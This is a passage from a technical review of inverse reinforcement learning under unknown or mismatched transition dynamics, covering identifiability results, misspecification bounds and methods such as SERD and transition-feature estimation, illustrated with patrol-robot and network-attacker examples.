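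Identical machines become different as they wear, so an observer who tests a new robot may not learn the dynamics of a worn one. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) studies this kind of problem, in which a learner and an expert have the same states, actions and reward function but different transition functions, and the learner knows only its own. Similarly, computer networks run on published protocols, but an attack may depend on a flaw that only the attacker has found.

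The objection also concerns only the real dynamics. Even a perfect simulator would not provide the expert's beliefs about the dynamics, which Herman and colleagues treat as a separate unknown.

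## How much of the reward can be recovered if the dynamics are unknown or wrong?

Suppose the learner has watched the patrol robot long enough to know its policy exactly, that is, the probability of every action in every state, but has had to guess the transition function. If the learner places no limits on the reward, some reward fits the robot's behaviour perfectly whatever transition function the learner assumes. The learner therefore cannot detect a bad guess by finding that no reward fits.

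### Why a wrong transition function still fits

Assume that the expert follows the soft choice rule described earlier, which makes better actions exponentially more likely. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum in that rule's denominator:

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

V(s) is roughly the long-run value of being in state s. The choice rule then becomes π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), and taking logarithms gives:

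log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Substituting this into the line above and rearranging gives the reward:

R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that this also works in reverse, provided the expert takes every action with some positive probability. The learner can pick any numbers it likes for V, one for each state, and the formula gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and those values. Nothing in the proof requires the transition function to be the real one. The learner can therefore put in any transition function T′:

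R′(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T′(s′|s,a) V(s′)

We can check this by imagining an expert with reward R′ in a world that follows T′. It values action a at R′(s,a) + γ Σ T′(s′|s,a) V(s′), which equals log π(a|s) + V(s). Under the soft rule, it takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of this value. V(s) is the same for every action, so it cancels, leaving π(a|s). This imaginary expert behaves exactly like the real one, so an observer can't tell from the robot's choices that T′ is wrong.

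In the corridor with 400 states and four actions, the reward consists of 1,600 numbers. The policy supplies only 1,200 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. Even if the learner knows T, 400 numbers remain undetermined, namely the value V(s) of each state. If the learner doesn't know T, it has another 638,400 unknown probabilities, and any combination of them is consistent with the policy.

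More data on the robot's choices would not help. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how quickly a learner can estimate the reward that a least-squares rule selects from the set of rewards that fit. More data makes that estimate more precise, but it gives no reason to think that the expert has this reward rather than another in the set.

One reward fits the robot's policy under every transition function. If the learner sets V(s) to zero in every state, T′ drops out of the formula and the reward is log π(a|s). This reward is higher for commands the robot is more likely to give in a state, regardless of where they take it. Errors about the dynamics don't affect this reward, but the learner also can't use it to predict what the robot would do if someone locked a door.

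The formula also shows how far off the reward will be if the learner has the right V and the wrong dynamics. Subtracting R from R′ gives:

R′(s,a) − R(s,a) = γ Σ_{s′} [T(s′|s,a) − T′(s′|s,a)] V(s′)

In the two-cell corridor, suppose V is 10 at the door and 4 in the hall, γ is 0.9, and "forward" works 90% of the time. A learner that assumes "forward" works 50% of the time will overestimate the reward for driving forward in the hall by 0.9 × 0.4 × (10 − 4) = 2.16. The robot keeps choosing a command that often fails under the learner's model, so the learner infers an extra reward for driving forward itself.

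The error is largest where an action's possible outcomes differ most in value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, two states can differ in value by 10. If the learner's estimate of the chance of reaching the better state is then off by ten percentage points, the inferred reward shifts by 0.9, almost the whole range. In practice the learner doesn't know V either, so its total error may be larger or smaller than this.

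So far, the learner has seen only the expert's choices. If it also sees where each action leads, it can check T′ directly. Cao and colleagues point out that an expert following the soft rule takes every action infinitely often, so a long enough record reveals T as well as the policy. With an uncooperative expert, the hidden commands and very rare mistakes discussed above make this difficult.

### When behaviour can contradict the assumed dynamics

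The learner can sometimes detect a wrong transition function if it restricts the reward, and algorithms that estimate the dynamics and the reward together need some restriction of this kind. Suppose it assumes that the robot's reward depends only on where the robot is, so that no command is pleasant or costly in itself. When the learner compares two actions a and b in the same state, the reward cancels:

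log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ Σ_{s′} [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,b)] V(s′)

Cao and colleagues proved that a state-only reward can explain the behaviour if and only if some V satisfies all these equations. The corridor gives 1,200 equations, three for each state, in 400 unknowns. If the transition function is wrong, the equations will often have no solution.

In a variant of the earlier two-cell corridor, the robot can cross in either direction or stay where it is. Both crossings succeed 90% of the time, and V is 2 higher at the door than in the hall. With γ = 0.9, the log-odds of trying to cross are 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62 in the hall and −1.62 at the door. The robot therefore tries to cross 83% of the time when it is in the hall and 17% when it is at the door.

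A learner might believe that the crossing to the door works 90% of the time but the crossing back works only 45% of the time. The robot's choices in the hall would then imply that V differs by 2, while its choices at the door would imply a difference of 4. These conflict, so the learner knows it has assumed something false. But if it believed that both crossings worked 45% of the time, it would get a difference of 4 from both cells and have no reason to doubt its assumptions. It would infer that the reward is 2.02 higher at the door than in the hall, when the true difference is 1.82.

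That undetected error is fairly harmless, but others are not. In the example of the attacker with two targets, the defender had one equation and one unknown, so any success rate fitted, including those that reversed the ranking of the targets.

The learner also can't tell from a contradiction which assumption to drop. The transition function may be right and the state-only restriction wrong, for example because the robot avoids driving where it can to save its battery. The choice rule could also be wrong.

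Even with the right transition function, a state-only reward can remain ambiguous. Suppose a robot has to move exactly one cell at every step, so that it alternates between odd and even cells. Adding c to the reward of every odd cell and subtracting c/γ from every even cell would not change its behaviour, because the changes cancel over each pair of steps. In a corridor where moves never fail, letting the robot stay still removes this ambiguity.

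### Preferences, beliefs and decision rules

T′ can also stand for the dynamics the expert believes in. The same derivation then shows that two agents with different beliefs and different rewards can behave identically, so choices alone can't separate what an agent wants from what it expects its actions to do.

Economists face this problem in dynamic discrete choice, which estimates people's preferences from their decisions over time. Rawat and Rust explain that its models assume people maximise their expected reward given their beliefs about the effects of their actions. Under a standard assumption about random influences on choices, these models give the same soft choice rule as IRL, so the formula for R′ also applies to them.

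One study that Rawat and Rust describe estimated the preferences of Danish car owners, who pay one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and used them to predict the effects of other tax rates. Two owners might keep old cars of the same model for different reasons. One doesn't care much for new cars, while the other would like one but expects the old car to run for years. Their choices look the same until a report shows that cars of that model tend to fail at twelve years old. The second owner might then sell, while the first might not.

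Economists often get around this problem by assuming that people have rational expectations, meaning that their beliefs match the real frequencies. They can then estimate those frequencies from data and use them as the beliefs. The Lunar Lander players studied by Reddy and colleagues would violate this assumption because they misjudged what the controls did. Researchers can also ask people what they expect, but a rival or an attacker has no reason to answer truthfully.

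The expert's behaviour depends not only on its reward and beliefs but also on its decision rule, which may include habits, short-sightedness and systematic mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied learners that know neither the reward nor the decision rule in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Armstrong and Mindermann proved that looking for the simplest combination of reward and decision rule that fits the behaviour always allows degenerate solutions.

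For example, a robot that drives to the door every time may want to reach the door and be good at it, or it may want to avoid the door and be consistently terrible at it. Its behaviour fits both explanations equally well. The second is barely more complicated than the first, because it only reverses the sign of the reward and has the robot pick the worst action instead of the best. Most observers would dismiss it, and they would almost certainly be right, but they would be relying on what they know about robots and the people who build them.

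### How much harm does a small error do?

A learner usually has some idea of the dynamics, so it matters whether a nearly correct transition function gives a nearly correct reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that if the learner's transition function has any error, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one. Their theorem covers the standard choice rules and almost any other rule under which only expected rewards affect behaviour. They presumed that a small error would still lead to *similar* optimal policies, but left the question for later work.

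A follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how far apart two rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate proved that if the transition function is even slightly wrong, the learner can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is below 0.5. In the worst case, the inferred reward may be no closer to the true one than an arbitrary reward is.

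This seems too pessimistic for an error of, say, one percentage point. The explanation is that Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action. In the two-target example, the attacker's choices reveal that an attempt on X, with its 30% chance of gaining 2, is worth 0.6 on average, compared with 1 for target Y. Suppose the defender assumes a success rate of 31% and lets failure have any value at all. It could then infer a reward of −68.4 for success and 31.6 for failure, because:

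0.31 × (−68.4) + 0.69 × 31.6 = 0.6

At the true success rate of 30%, this reward makes an attempt on X worth 1.6. Someone who planned with it would attack X, although the attacker's real reward favours Y. The defender could choose still larger numbers for the reward and rank X and Y wrongly even if its error in the success rate were a thousandth of a percentage point.

No sensible defender would choose such a reward. If the defender assumed that a failed attack is worth nothing, it would infer that success is worth 0.6/0.31 = 1.94, close to the true value of 2. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their result, but the restricted set then has to contain the true reward. That may be hard to ensure here, since an attacker could lose something when an attack fails, such as its access to the network.

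The theorems also set a very demanding standard, since a single pair of rewards that the learner could confuse breaks the guarantee, however unlikely that pair is. By the same standard, under the soft choice rule, even an arbitrarily small error in the estimate of the expert's policy can break the guarantee. Every learner with a finite amount of data makes such errors, so a learner with a perfect transition function would not have the guarantee either. The theorems show that a learner can't rely on a small error in T being harmless, but they don't show that it will usually do much damage.

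Some of the learner's other assumptions matter less than the dynamics. Skalse and Abate found that a learner can be wrong by any amount about how randomly the expert chooses and still rank policies correctly, as long as its other assumptions are correct. But the learner is as sensitive to errors in the discount factor as to errors in the transition function, and observers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

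### What it costs to act on the wrong dynamics

A learner trying to do the expert's task may not need the expert's exact reward. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* examines how much worse such a learner performs when the expert acted under different dynamics. The learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL, so it looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. But it plans with its own transition function, T_L, while the expert acted under T_E.

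The paper compares this learner with one whose expert shared its dynamics. It proves that the difference in value, measured by the true reward in the learner's own world, is at most:

γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × d

R_max is the size of the largest reward. Each state and action has a total absolute difference between T_L and T_E, summed over all next states, and d is the largest of these totals. If "forward" works 90% of the time for one robot and 80% for the other, and nothing else differs, d is 0.2.

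With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 90 × d. Every policy's value in such a world lies between −10 and 10, so two values can differ by at most 20, and the limit is uninformative once d is above about 0.22. At d = 0.02 the limit is 1.8, which is more informative. Learners that build a simulator of the expert's world could use the formula to decide how accurate the simulator needs to be.

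A small example in the paper shows where the loss comes from. A robot starts at a junction between a good room, with a reward of 1 per step, and a bad room, with a reward of −1 per step. It stays forever in whichever room it enters. One action leads to the good room but sometimes slips into the bad one, and the other always leads to the bad room. Suppose the expert slips 10% of the time and the learner never slips. To match the expert's visits, the learner has to end up in the bad room 10% of the time, which it can do only by going there on purpose. With γ = 0.9, this lowers its value from 9 to 7.2.

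The paper describes its limit as tight because the loss in this example grows in proportion to d. But the actual loss is 9 × d, a tenth of what the limit allows.

If the learner's actions sometimes fail and the expert's don't, no policy can match how often the expert visits each state, which at least alerts the learner that their dynamics differ. If the learner's actions are more reliable than the expert's, it finds a policy that matches those visits exactly, so it can't tell from the fit that the dynamics differ.

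The paper's remedy is to train the learner against an imaginary opponent, which takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst move it can. The learner adjusts its reward and policy until the combined behaviour matches the expert's visits. In the example, an opponent that takes over 10% of the time accounts for every visit to the bad room, so the learner can always head for the good room and the loss disappears. However, this method has a weaker general guarantee than the standard one, because its limit on the loss includes an extra term that grows with the opponent's strength.

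In experiments on four grid worlds and a fifth world with coloured objects, the researchers varied how often a move sent the agent to a random cell, from 0 to 20% for the expert and from 0 to 10% for the learner. As the expert's moves became less reliable than the learner's, the standard method did steadily worse, while the robust method performed nearly as well as a learner that knew the true reward. When the expert's moves were reliable, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one, probably because it allowed for random moves that didn't happen.

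The main results used whichever of four values of α worked best, so a learner that has to choose α in advance may do less well. The paper suggests choosing it from a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics. The learner then needs to know only roughly how wrong its own transition function might be, which is much easier to find out than the expert's exact function. But the experiments measured how well the learner performed, not how close its reward was to the expert's, so they are less reassuring for an observer who wants to know what a rival wants.

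### Watching the same expert under different dynamics

If a robot always takes the left-hand passage, it may like the passage or it may like what lies beyond it. Someone who rerouted the passage could find out which by seeing whether the robot still used it. Cao and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. Suppose the learner knows an expert's policies π₁ and π₂ under two transition functions, T₁ and T₂, and the reward is the same in both cases. The formula for the reward must then give the same answer twice:

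log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T₁(s′|s,a) V₁(s′) = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T₂(s′|s,a) V₂(s′)

The corridor gives 1,600 of these equations, one for each state and action, and they contain 800 unknown values. If T₁ and T₂ differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect choices. Equations from two experts with the same reward but different discount factors can sometimes do the same.

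Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to check whether two transition functions are different enough. The learner arranges them in a single matrix and computes its rank (the number of independent columns), which must be 2n − 1 for n states. In a 100-cell grid, the condition held for two worlds that differed only in how often a move went astray, 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other. It also held in all 100 trials with randomly generated transition functions.

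Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts can reveal the full reward if part of the state changes in a way that depends only on its own past, as the weather does. A robot that can't affect the rain will behave the same whether or not it likes rain. The learner may still be able to predict what the robot will do. In a windy grid world, observing experts under four wind patterns was enough to predict the best behaviour under others, even though the reward remained ambiguous.

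This approach still requires the learner to know the dynamics, and it now needs two transition functions instead of one. However, the learner is more likely to notice an error, because a wrong pair will often make the equations contradict each other. Suppose the defender in the two-target example removes some guards, which doubles the attacker's success rate on X from 0.3 to 0.6, and the attacker knows this. From the attacker's choices, the defender can infer that an attempt on X was worth 0.6 before the change and 1.2 after it. If the defender believes the rates are 0.3 and 0.5, it will infer that success was worth 2 at first and 2.4 later, and will realise that something is wrong. But if it believes the rates are 0.4 and 0.8, it will infer 1.5 both times and miss the error.

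Estimating the transition functions also makes the rank unreliable, because a tiny error can change it. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a measure of how distinct the two worlds are to be more than about 2.5 times the largest error in the estimated matrices, for four actions and γ = 0.9. Halving that error takes roughly four times as many samples.

An expert robot with a deadline may provide the necessary variation. With one step left, its choices reflect only the immediate reward and the value of the state where it finishes. With ten steps left, they also reflect rewards it could collect later. Cao and colleagues proved that comparing the two can determine the reward up to a constant, without any change to the environment. The learner has to know the transition function and the value of each final state. The reward also has to stay the same throughout, and the robot's actions must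 be able to take it along sufficiently varied routes.

When the learner can choose the dynamics, it can look for the most informative ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a learner calculate how much the expert's policy under each candidate set of dynamics would change if part of the reward changed slightly. If the policy wouldn't change, no number of demonstrations under those dynamics can reveal that part of the reward. The learner first cycles through all the candidates to get a reasonable estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests demonstrations under the dynamics that are most informative about the parts it is still unsure of.

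The loss from acting on the inferred reward falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, even under the least favourable candidate dynamics. This rate doesn't depend on the number of candidates, although the initial cycle takes longer with more of them. The guarantee assumes that the learner knows the right reward features and how randomly the expert chooses. The learner's calculations also use every candidate's transition function.

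With an unwilling expert, someone still has to change the conditions, and the expert has to notice each change and keep the same goals. A defender is fairly well placed to make the changes, because it can reconfigure its own network and knows what it has altered. But an attacker that hasn't discovered the change will keep acting on its old beliefs, so the defender will put the wrong T₂ into its equations. Governments can act more openly. When a government changes a tax, even firms that would never explain their aims know the new rate and have to respond to it.

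An intruder watching the corridor can't rearrange it without giving itself away, so it has to wait for conditions to change. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing a single expert as it adapts to a changing environment, which doesn't require the expert's consent. For example, the corridor floor might be wet on nights when it has been cleaned. The intruder would need to watch enough patrols on both wet and dry nights, and would still have to know how well this robot, with its worn wheel, drives on each surface.

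## Can the learner estimate the expert's dynamics along with its reward?

An intruder that doesn't know how a patrol robot drives still has a recording of what the robot did and, where the view was clear, where it ended up. The intruder could try to infer both the reward and the transition function from this recording. Many combinations of reward and dynamics fit the same behaviour, so the intruder can succeed only by using prior knowledge to restrict the candidates.

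### Fitting both at once

A two-stage learner estimates T by counting where each action led, then runs ordinary IRL with that estimate, so any error in the estimate carries over into the reward. Herman and colleagues proposed fitting the reward and T together, a method they call simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics (SERD).

SERD looks for the reward and dynamics that make the whole recording most likely. For each observed step, in which the expert took action a in state s and arrived in s′, the log-likelihood adds two terms:

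L = Σ [ log π(a|s) + log T(s′|s,a) ]

The first term measures how well the model explains the expert's choice, and the second measures how well it explains what happened next. A two-stage learner estimates T from the second term alone. In SERD, T also affects the first term, because the expert's policy depends on where it expects its actions to lead. Economists fit similar models. Rawat and Rust describe using a likelihood to infer people's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about transitions from their states and choices.

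The first term can provide information about outcomes the learner has never seen. Suppose the attacker from the earlier example has a third target, Z, which holds a copy of the data on X. The defender has seen enough attacks on X to know that they succeed 30% of the time, and has worked out that a success is worth 2. Its logs record attempts on Z but not how they ended. If the attacker chooses Y about 2.23 times as often as Z, the log-odds are 0.8. Calling the unknown success rate on Z q, the defender solves:

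0.8 = 1 − 2q

q = 0.1

The defender has learned how often attacks on Z succeed without seeing the result of any of them. But it had to assume that the copy on Z is worth as much as the original. If the copy were out of date and worth only 1, the same choices would imply that attacks on Z succeed 20% of the time.

To fit a longer recording, SERD starts with a rough estimate of T from the observed transitions. It computes the policy that the current reward and dynamics imply, calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter that policy, and adjusts all the parameters to make the recording more likely. It then repeats these three steps. The second step is itself iterative, and each iteration takes on the order of (|S||A|)² operations per parameter, or about 2.6 million for the corridor with 400 states and four actions.

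Herman and colleagues' general formulation has separate transition functions for the real world and for the expert's beliefs. If the two can differ freely, the likelihood splits into two parts that share no parameters. Observed outcomes then help estimate only the real dynamics, so the learner must infer both the reward and the expert's beliefs from the expert's choices alone. Herman and colleagues therefore assumed in their experiments that the expert knew the true dynamics, so the same transition function T appeared in both parts.

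The simulated test of SERD used a satellite photograph divided into a grid. In each cell, an agent could move in one of four directions or stay put. On open ground, a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise sent the agent to one side. In forest, a move succeeded only 30% of the time. The agent had to weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer but more reliable routes in the open. Its reward depended on reaching a goal and on the brightness of the image, which favoured roads.

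SERD predicted the agent's behaviour better than maximum causal entropy IRL with a separately estimated T, and it needed far fewer demonstrations to do well. Its estimated transition probabilities were also closer to the true ones. When the researchers applied the learned reward and dynamics to a second photograph, SERD again predicted behaviour best. This test is useful because an agent in a new place may often face situations that were rare or absent in the recording.

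However, the learner began with a lot of information in place of T. It knew which cells were forest, that all forest cells behaved alike, that all open cells behaved alike, and that a move could only end in the same cell or one of its four neighbours. This left nine sets of five probabilities to estimate, one for each direction on each kind of terrain and one for staying put. The learner also had the right reward features and assumed that the expert's beliefs were correct.

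An intruder with a floor plan might know most of this about a corridor. The plan wouldn't show a worn wheel, but the wheel would probably affect the robot similarly wherever the floor was the same, so a model that shares probabilities between cells could estimate its effect.

### Breaking actions into shared parts

Bogert and Doshi, in *Toward Estimating Others' Transition Models Under Occlusion for Multi-Robot IRL*, dealt with a harder case, in which large parts of the expert's surroundings are out of sight, so the learner can't count the moves made there. Their method uses the moves in view to estimate how reliable the expert robot's components are, then uses those estimates to predict the moves out of view.

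The learner first specifies an intended next state for every action in every state, which is where the robot would go if nothing went wrong. It then lists the things that have to work for the move to succeed, which Bogert calls transition features. Driving forward, for example, requires both wheels to turn properly, the navigation system to know where the robot is, and the floor not to be slippery. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities that each of these works:

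T(s, a, intended state) = Pr(feature 1 works) × Pr(feature 2 works) × …

Suppose that only a robot's wheels can fail. An observer sees the robot's forward moves, which use both wheels, succeed 72% of the time, and turns that use only the right wheel succeed 90% of the time. The left wheel must therefore work 0.72/0.9 = 80% of the time. This lets the observer predict how often a turn that uses only the left wheel will succeed, even if a pillar has always hidden that turn from view.

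The observed moves often don't determine the individual probabilities. If the observer had seen only the forward moves, it would know that the two probabilities multiply to 0.72, but not what each one is. Of the pairs that fit, Bogert chooses the one with the greatest total entropy, which means assuming as little as possible beyond what the observations require. Here that gives each wheel a probability of about 0.85. This choice is reasonable if the observer knows nothing else about the wheels, but if only one wheel is bad, the observer would wrongly infer that both are slightly worn.

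If a feature plays no part in any observed move, the learner can't estimate how often that feature fails. The learner can still get an upper limit on how often moves that use the feature succeed, by assuming that the feature never fails.

The learner also needs an error model, which describes where the robot goes when a move fails. Bogert considered four in the patrol experiments: the robot stays where it is, ends up where one of its other actions would have taken it, lands in a state within a metre, or lands anywhere. The learner picks the model that makes the observed failures most likely. In these experiments, that was always the one in which the robot stays where it is, because a slow robot usually failed by not reaching the next cell in time.

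In the corridor, four features would reduce the 1,600 unknown success rates to four unknown numbers. To use them, the learner needs to know the intended next states, the correct features, which moves use each feature, and a suitable error model. This is often realistic for robots, and Bogert points out that the learner can add states and actions to its model until the structure fits. It is much less realistic for an attacker in a computer network, because the defender may not know what has to go right for an attack to succeed.

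Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that features fail independently, which Bogert describes as a simplification. A patch of oil might make both wheels slip at once. If each wheel slips 10% of the time and they always slip together, forward moves succeed 90% of the time, but multiplying would give 81%.

Finding the probabilities with the greatest entropy can be slow when there are many combinations of features. Bogert therefore developed an approximation. On a problem with 496 constraints, it took about 0.005 seconds, while the exact method took about one second. On patrol data, the median difference between the approximate and exact probabilities was 0.047. The approximation applies only if every feature works at least half the time.

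### The patrol with a damaged wheel

Bogert tested the method on the task described earlier, in which an intruder robot with a limited view has to slip past two patrollers. In some trials, one patroller had a damaged left wheel, which the intruder didn't know about. The intruder estimated the patrollers' dynamics before their rewards and, unlike SERD, didn't use their choices to improve its estimate of T.

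Bogert used physical robots to compare this intruder with one that assumed every move succeeds 90% of the time, and with a random baseline. Each figure in the table comes from ten runs.

| Intruder's method | Success with one patroller damaged | Success with neither damaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned dynamics | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Dynamics fixed at 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Learning the dynamics succeeded more often in both conditions, but only by one run in ten. If two methods each had a 50% chance of success per run, a given one would succeed more often than the other over ten runs each about 41% of the time. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 83%. Bogert would have needed nearly 400 runs per method to distinguish reliably between true rates of 60% and 50%. Even with the two conditions pooled, the gap between the intruder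 that learned the dynamics, which succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, and the random one, which succeeded in 6, could plausibly be due to chance.

The simulations are more informative because Bogert could run many more of them. When one of a patroller's wheels was damaged, intruders that learned the dynamics succeeded more often than otherwise identical ones that used fixed success rates. The method also found the fault, giving the damaged patroller's left wheel a significantly lower probability of working than its right wheel. When neither wheel was damaged, it gave them similar probabilities.

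Bogert also tried a popular general-purpose estimator, which models each step as a network of linked probabilities and repeatedly fills in missing observations with its current best guess. It failed to find a plan of attack in time in all runs where part of the route was hidden and in 90% of runs with a full view. The other methods timed out in fewer than 4% of runs. The general-purpose estimator did badly even with a full view, probably because a patrolling robot takes so few of its available actions. The comparison mainly shows how much the learner gains from knowing which moves depend on the same parts.

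In all these experiments, the intruder assumed that the patrollers planned with their real dynamics, but a robot whose wheel recently failed may still plan as if the wheel worked.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

A learner can find out what an expert believes its actions will do by watching it pursue a goal the learner already knows. Reddy and colleagues did this with people playing Lunar Lander. The game had nine possible landing sites, each a separate task with a known reward. The researchers looked for the physics that would make the players' choices most likely, assuming that players followed the soft choice rule. A learner can then use these believed dynamics to infer rewards in tasks where the goal is unknown.

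A single task isn't enough to infer the player's beliefs about the dynamics. If the player always heads for the same spot, the learner can explain every action by supposing the player believes every button leads straight there. Several tasks rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain how the player heads for different places.

Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs to mistakes about which action does what. If b stands for the action whose real effect the player expects, the believed dynamics are:

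T_believed(s′|s,a) = Σ_b f(b|s,a) T(s′|s,b)

Here f(b|s,a) is the probability that a player who chooses a expects it to do what b really does. For example, a player who has confused left with right expects "left" to do what "right" does. In simulations, this restriction helped when the player's beliefs were close to the truth. The restriction requires the learner to know the real dynamics, T, and the method as a whole assumes that the learner knows T or has learned it separately. A learner that doesn't have T therefore has to learn it in addition to working out the expert's beliefs.

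For the human players, Reddy and colleagues described the believed physics with seven numbers, including engine power and game speed. The fitted model had a slower speed than the real game, which is consistent with the players' habit of crashing as if they had underestimated gravity. A player's true beliefs can't be observed, so the researchers tested the model indirectly. They used it to infer where a player was trying to go, and had a program take whichever action would lead there in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. They also managed 84 actions a minute, up from 18.

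In a simulated grid world, Reddy and colleagues compared their method, which first learns the beliefs from known tasks, with a version of SERD that had to learn the reward and the beliefs at the same time. The SERD version did better than chance but much worse than their method. They note that their method can in principle work when the rewards are unknown, but that this usually makes the right beliefs too hard to learn.

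A rival won't tell the observer its goals, but they may sometimes be obvious. For example, a patrol robot with a nearly empty battery is almost certainly heading for its charger. If it turns into a blocked passage, the observer can conclude that the robot's map is wrong. When the robot later turns into the same passage on an ordinary patrol, the observer won't wrongly infer that it finds entering the passage rewarding. But such occasions may be rare, and the observer learns only the beliefs that matter for reaching the charger.

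Knowing the expert's goal can also help the learner estimate the real dynamics. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2023) reverses the usual problem by giving the learner the reward and the policy of a nearly optimal expert, and having it estimate T. The motivating example is medicine, where the aims of treatment may be clear but doctors rarely try treatments they expect to fail. The learner starts with a range of transition functions that fit the recorded outcomes. It then discards any under which an action the expert never took would have been better than the expert's choice, or about as good.

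In the example of the attacker with two targets, suppose the defender knows that X is worth 2 and Y is worth 1, and that the attacker knows its own chances and never makes mistakes. If the attacker always chooses Y, then 2p must be less than 1, so the defender can infer that attacks on X would succeed less than half the time, even though it has never seen one.

Benac and colleagues tested their method on an artificial problem with 15 states and six actions. They planned with each estimate of T and checked whether the resulting policy chose the best action. With a fully optimal expert, planning with the most likely T from the recorded outcomes found the best action in 67% of states with 15 recorded episodes and 83% with 300. Their method scored 100% in both cases. The learner already had the expert's policy and rejected every T inconsistent with it, so this score shows only that the estimates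 were consistent with the expert's choices, not how close they were to the true T.

Later work has studied how much of an agent's model of the world an observer can recover in this way. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a simple case in which an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. If the agent wants only to cure the patient, its choice shows which treatment it thinks is more likely to work. *General agents contain world models* (2025) presents an algorithm that recovers the environment's dynamics from the policy of an agent that can pursue many goals. The error bound depends on how capable the agent is. The paper distinguishes these dynamics from the model the agent uses to choose its actions, which could be recovered only with further assumptions about the agent's consistency.

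### Learning beliefs and reward without known goals

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with animals, which can't explain what they want or how they think a task works. One approach, inverse rational control, assumes that an animal acts sensibly given its beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applied it to a simulated animal foraging for food at two boxes. From 5,000 time points, the method recovered parameters close to the true ones, and its estimates of the animal's beliefs about the boxes at each moment correlated strongly with the actual beliefs. The experimenter could see all the evidence the simulated animal received, including colour cues, locations and rewards, whereas an observer watching a patrol robot would have to guess what the robot's sensors were detecting.

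*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the approach to smooth movement. The researchers first trained artificial agents to behave optimally under a range of possible task dynamics. They then searched for the reward and assumed dynamics under which a trained agent would best match the observed behaviour. This worked for a simulated agent whose true parameters they knew. The range of possible dynamics takes the place of T here, so the method is unlikely to help if the expert's beliefs about the dynamics fall outside that range.

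Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner decide how much to trust the expert's beliefs. For each observed step, their method scores a candidate reward and a candidate set of believed dynamics by:

log π(a|s) + λ log T_believed(s′|s,a)

The number λ represents how accurate the learner assumes the expert's beliefs are. If λ is large, the believed dynamics have to match what happened in the recording. If λ is close to zero, they can be almost anything that explains the expert's choices. Wei and colleagues compare λ = 0.001 to Herman and colleagues' method, but the version Herman and colleagues tested, in which the expert's beliefs were correct, has the same form as λ = 1.

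Wei and colleagues tested different values of λ in a five-by-five grid. The expert travelled from the bottom left corner to the top right, the only cell with a high reward, and every move succeeded. The learner had 100 trajectories of 50 steps each. It expressed the reward as a share for each cell, and the correct share for the top right corner was 1. With λ = 0.001, the learner gave that corner 0.21 and spread much of the rest over cells further away. It gave the corner 0.43 with λ = 0.5 and 0.41 with λ = 10, with most of the remainder in nearby cells.

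The dynamics learned with λ = 0.001 also included diagonal moves, which the grid didn't allow, and these tended to point towards the goal. This is a milder form of the problem that Reddy and colleagues had with a single task. The learner can explain an action by giving its destination a high reward, or by assuming that the expert is too optimistic about where the action leads. With so little weight on the recorded outcomes, it did some of both. A learner that estimated the dynamics first and then held them constant also learned illegal moves, but these pointed in random directions.

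So this method replaces knowledge of T with a judgement about how well the expert understands its surroundings. A learner could reasonably choose a high λ for a robot that has patrolled the same building for years. The right value is less clear for an attacker exploring an unfamiliar network. The attacker may well have false beliefs, but a low λ would let the learner attribute false beliefs to the attacker that the attacker doesn't have.

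A high λ also makes the learner cautious, so that it avoids places and actions the expert never tried. The believed dynamics have to match the recording where it shows what happened, but elsewhere the fitting process favours dynamics under which the learner's own policy would do badly. This caution suits a learner meant to do the expert's task, but it could mislead an observer trying to predict a rival, such as the patrol robot that saves its top speed for chasing intruders.

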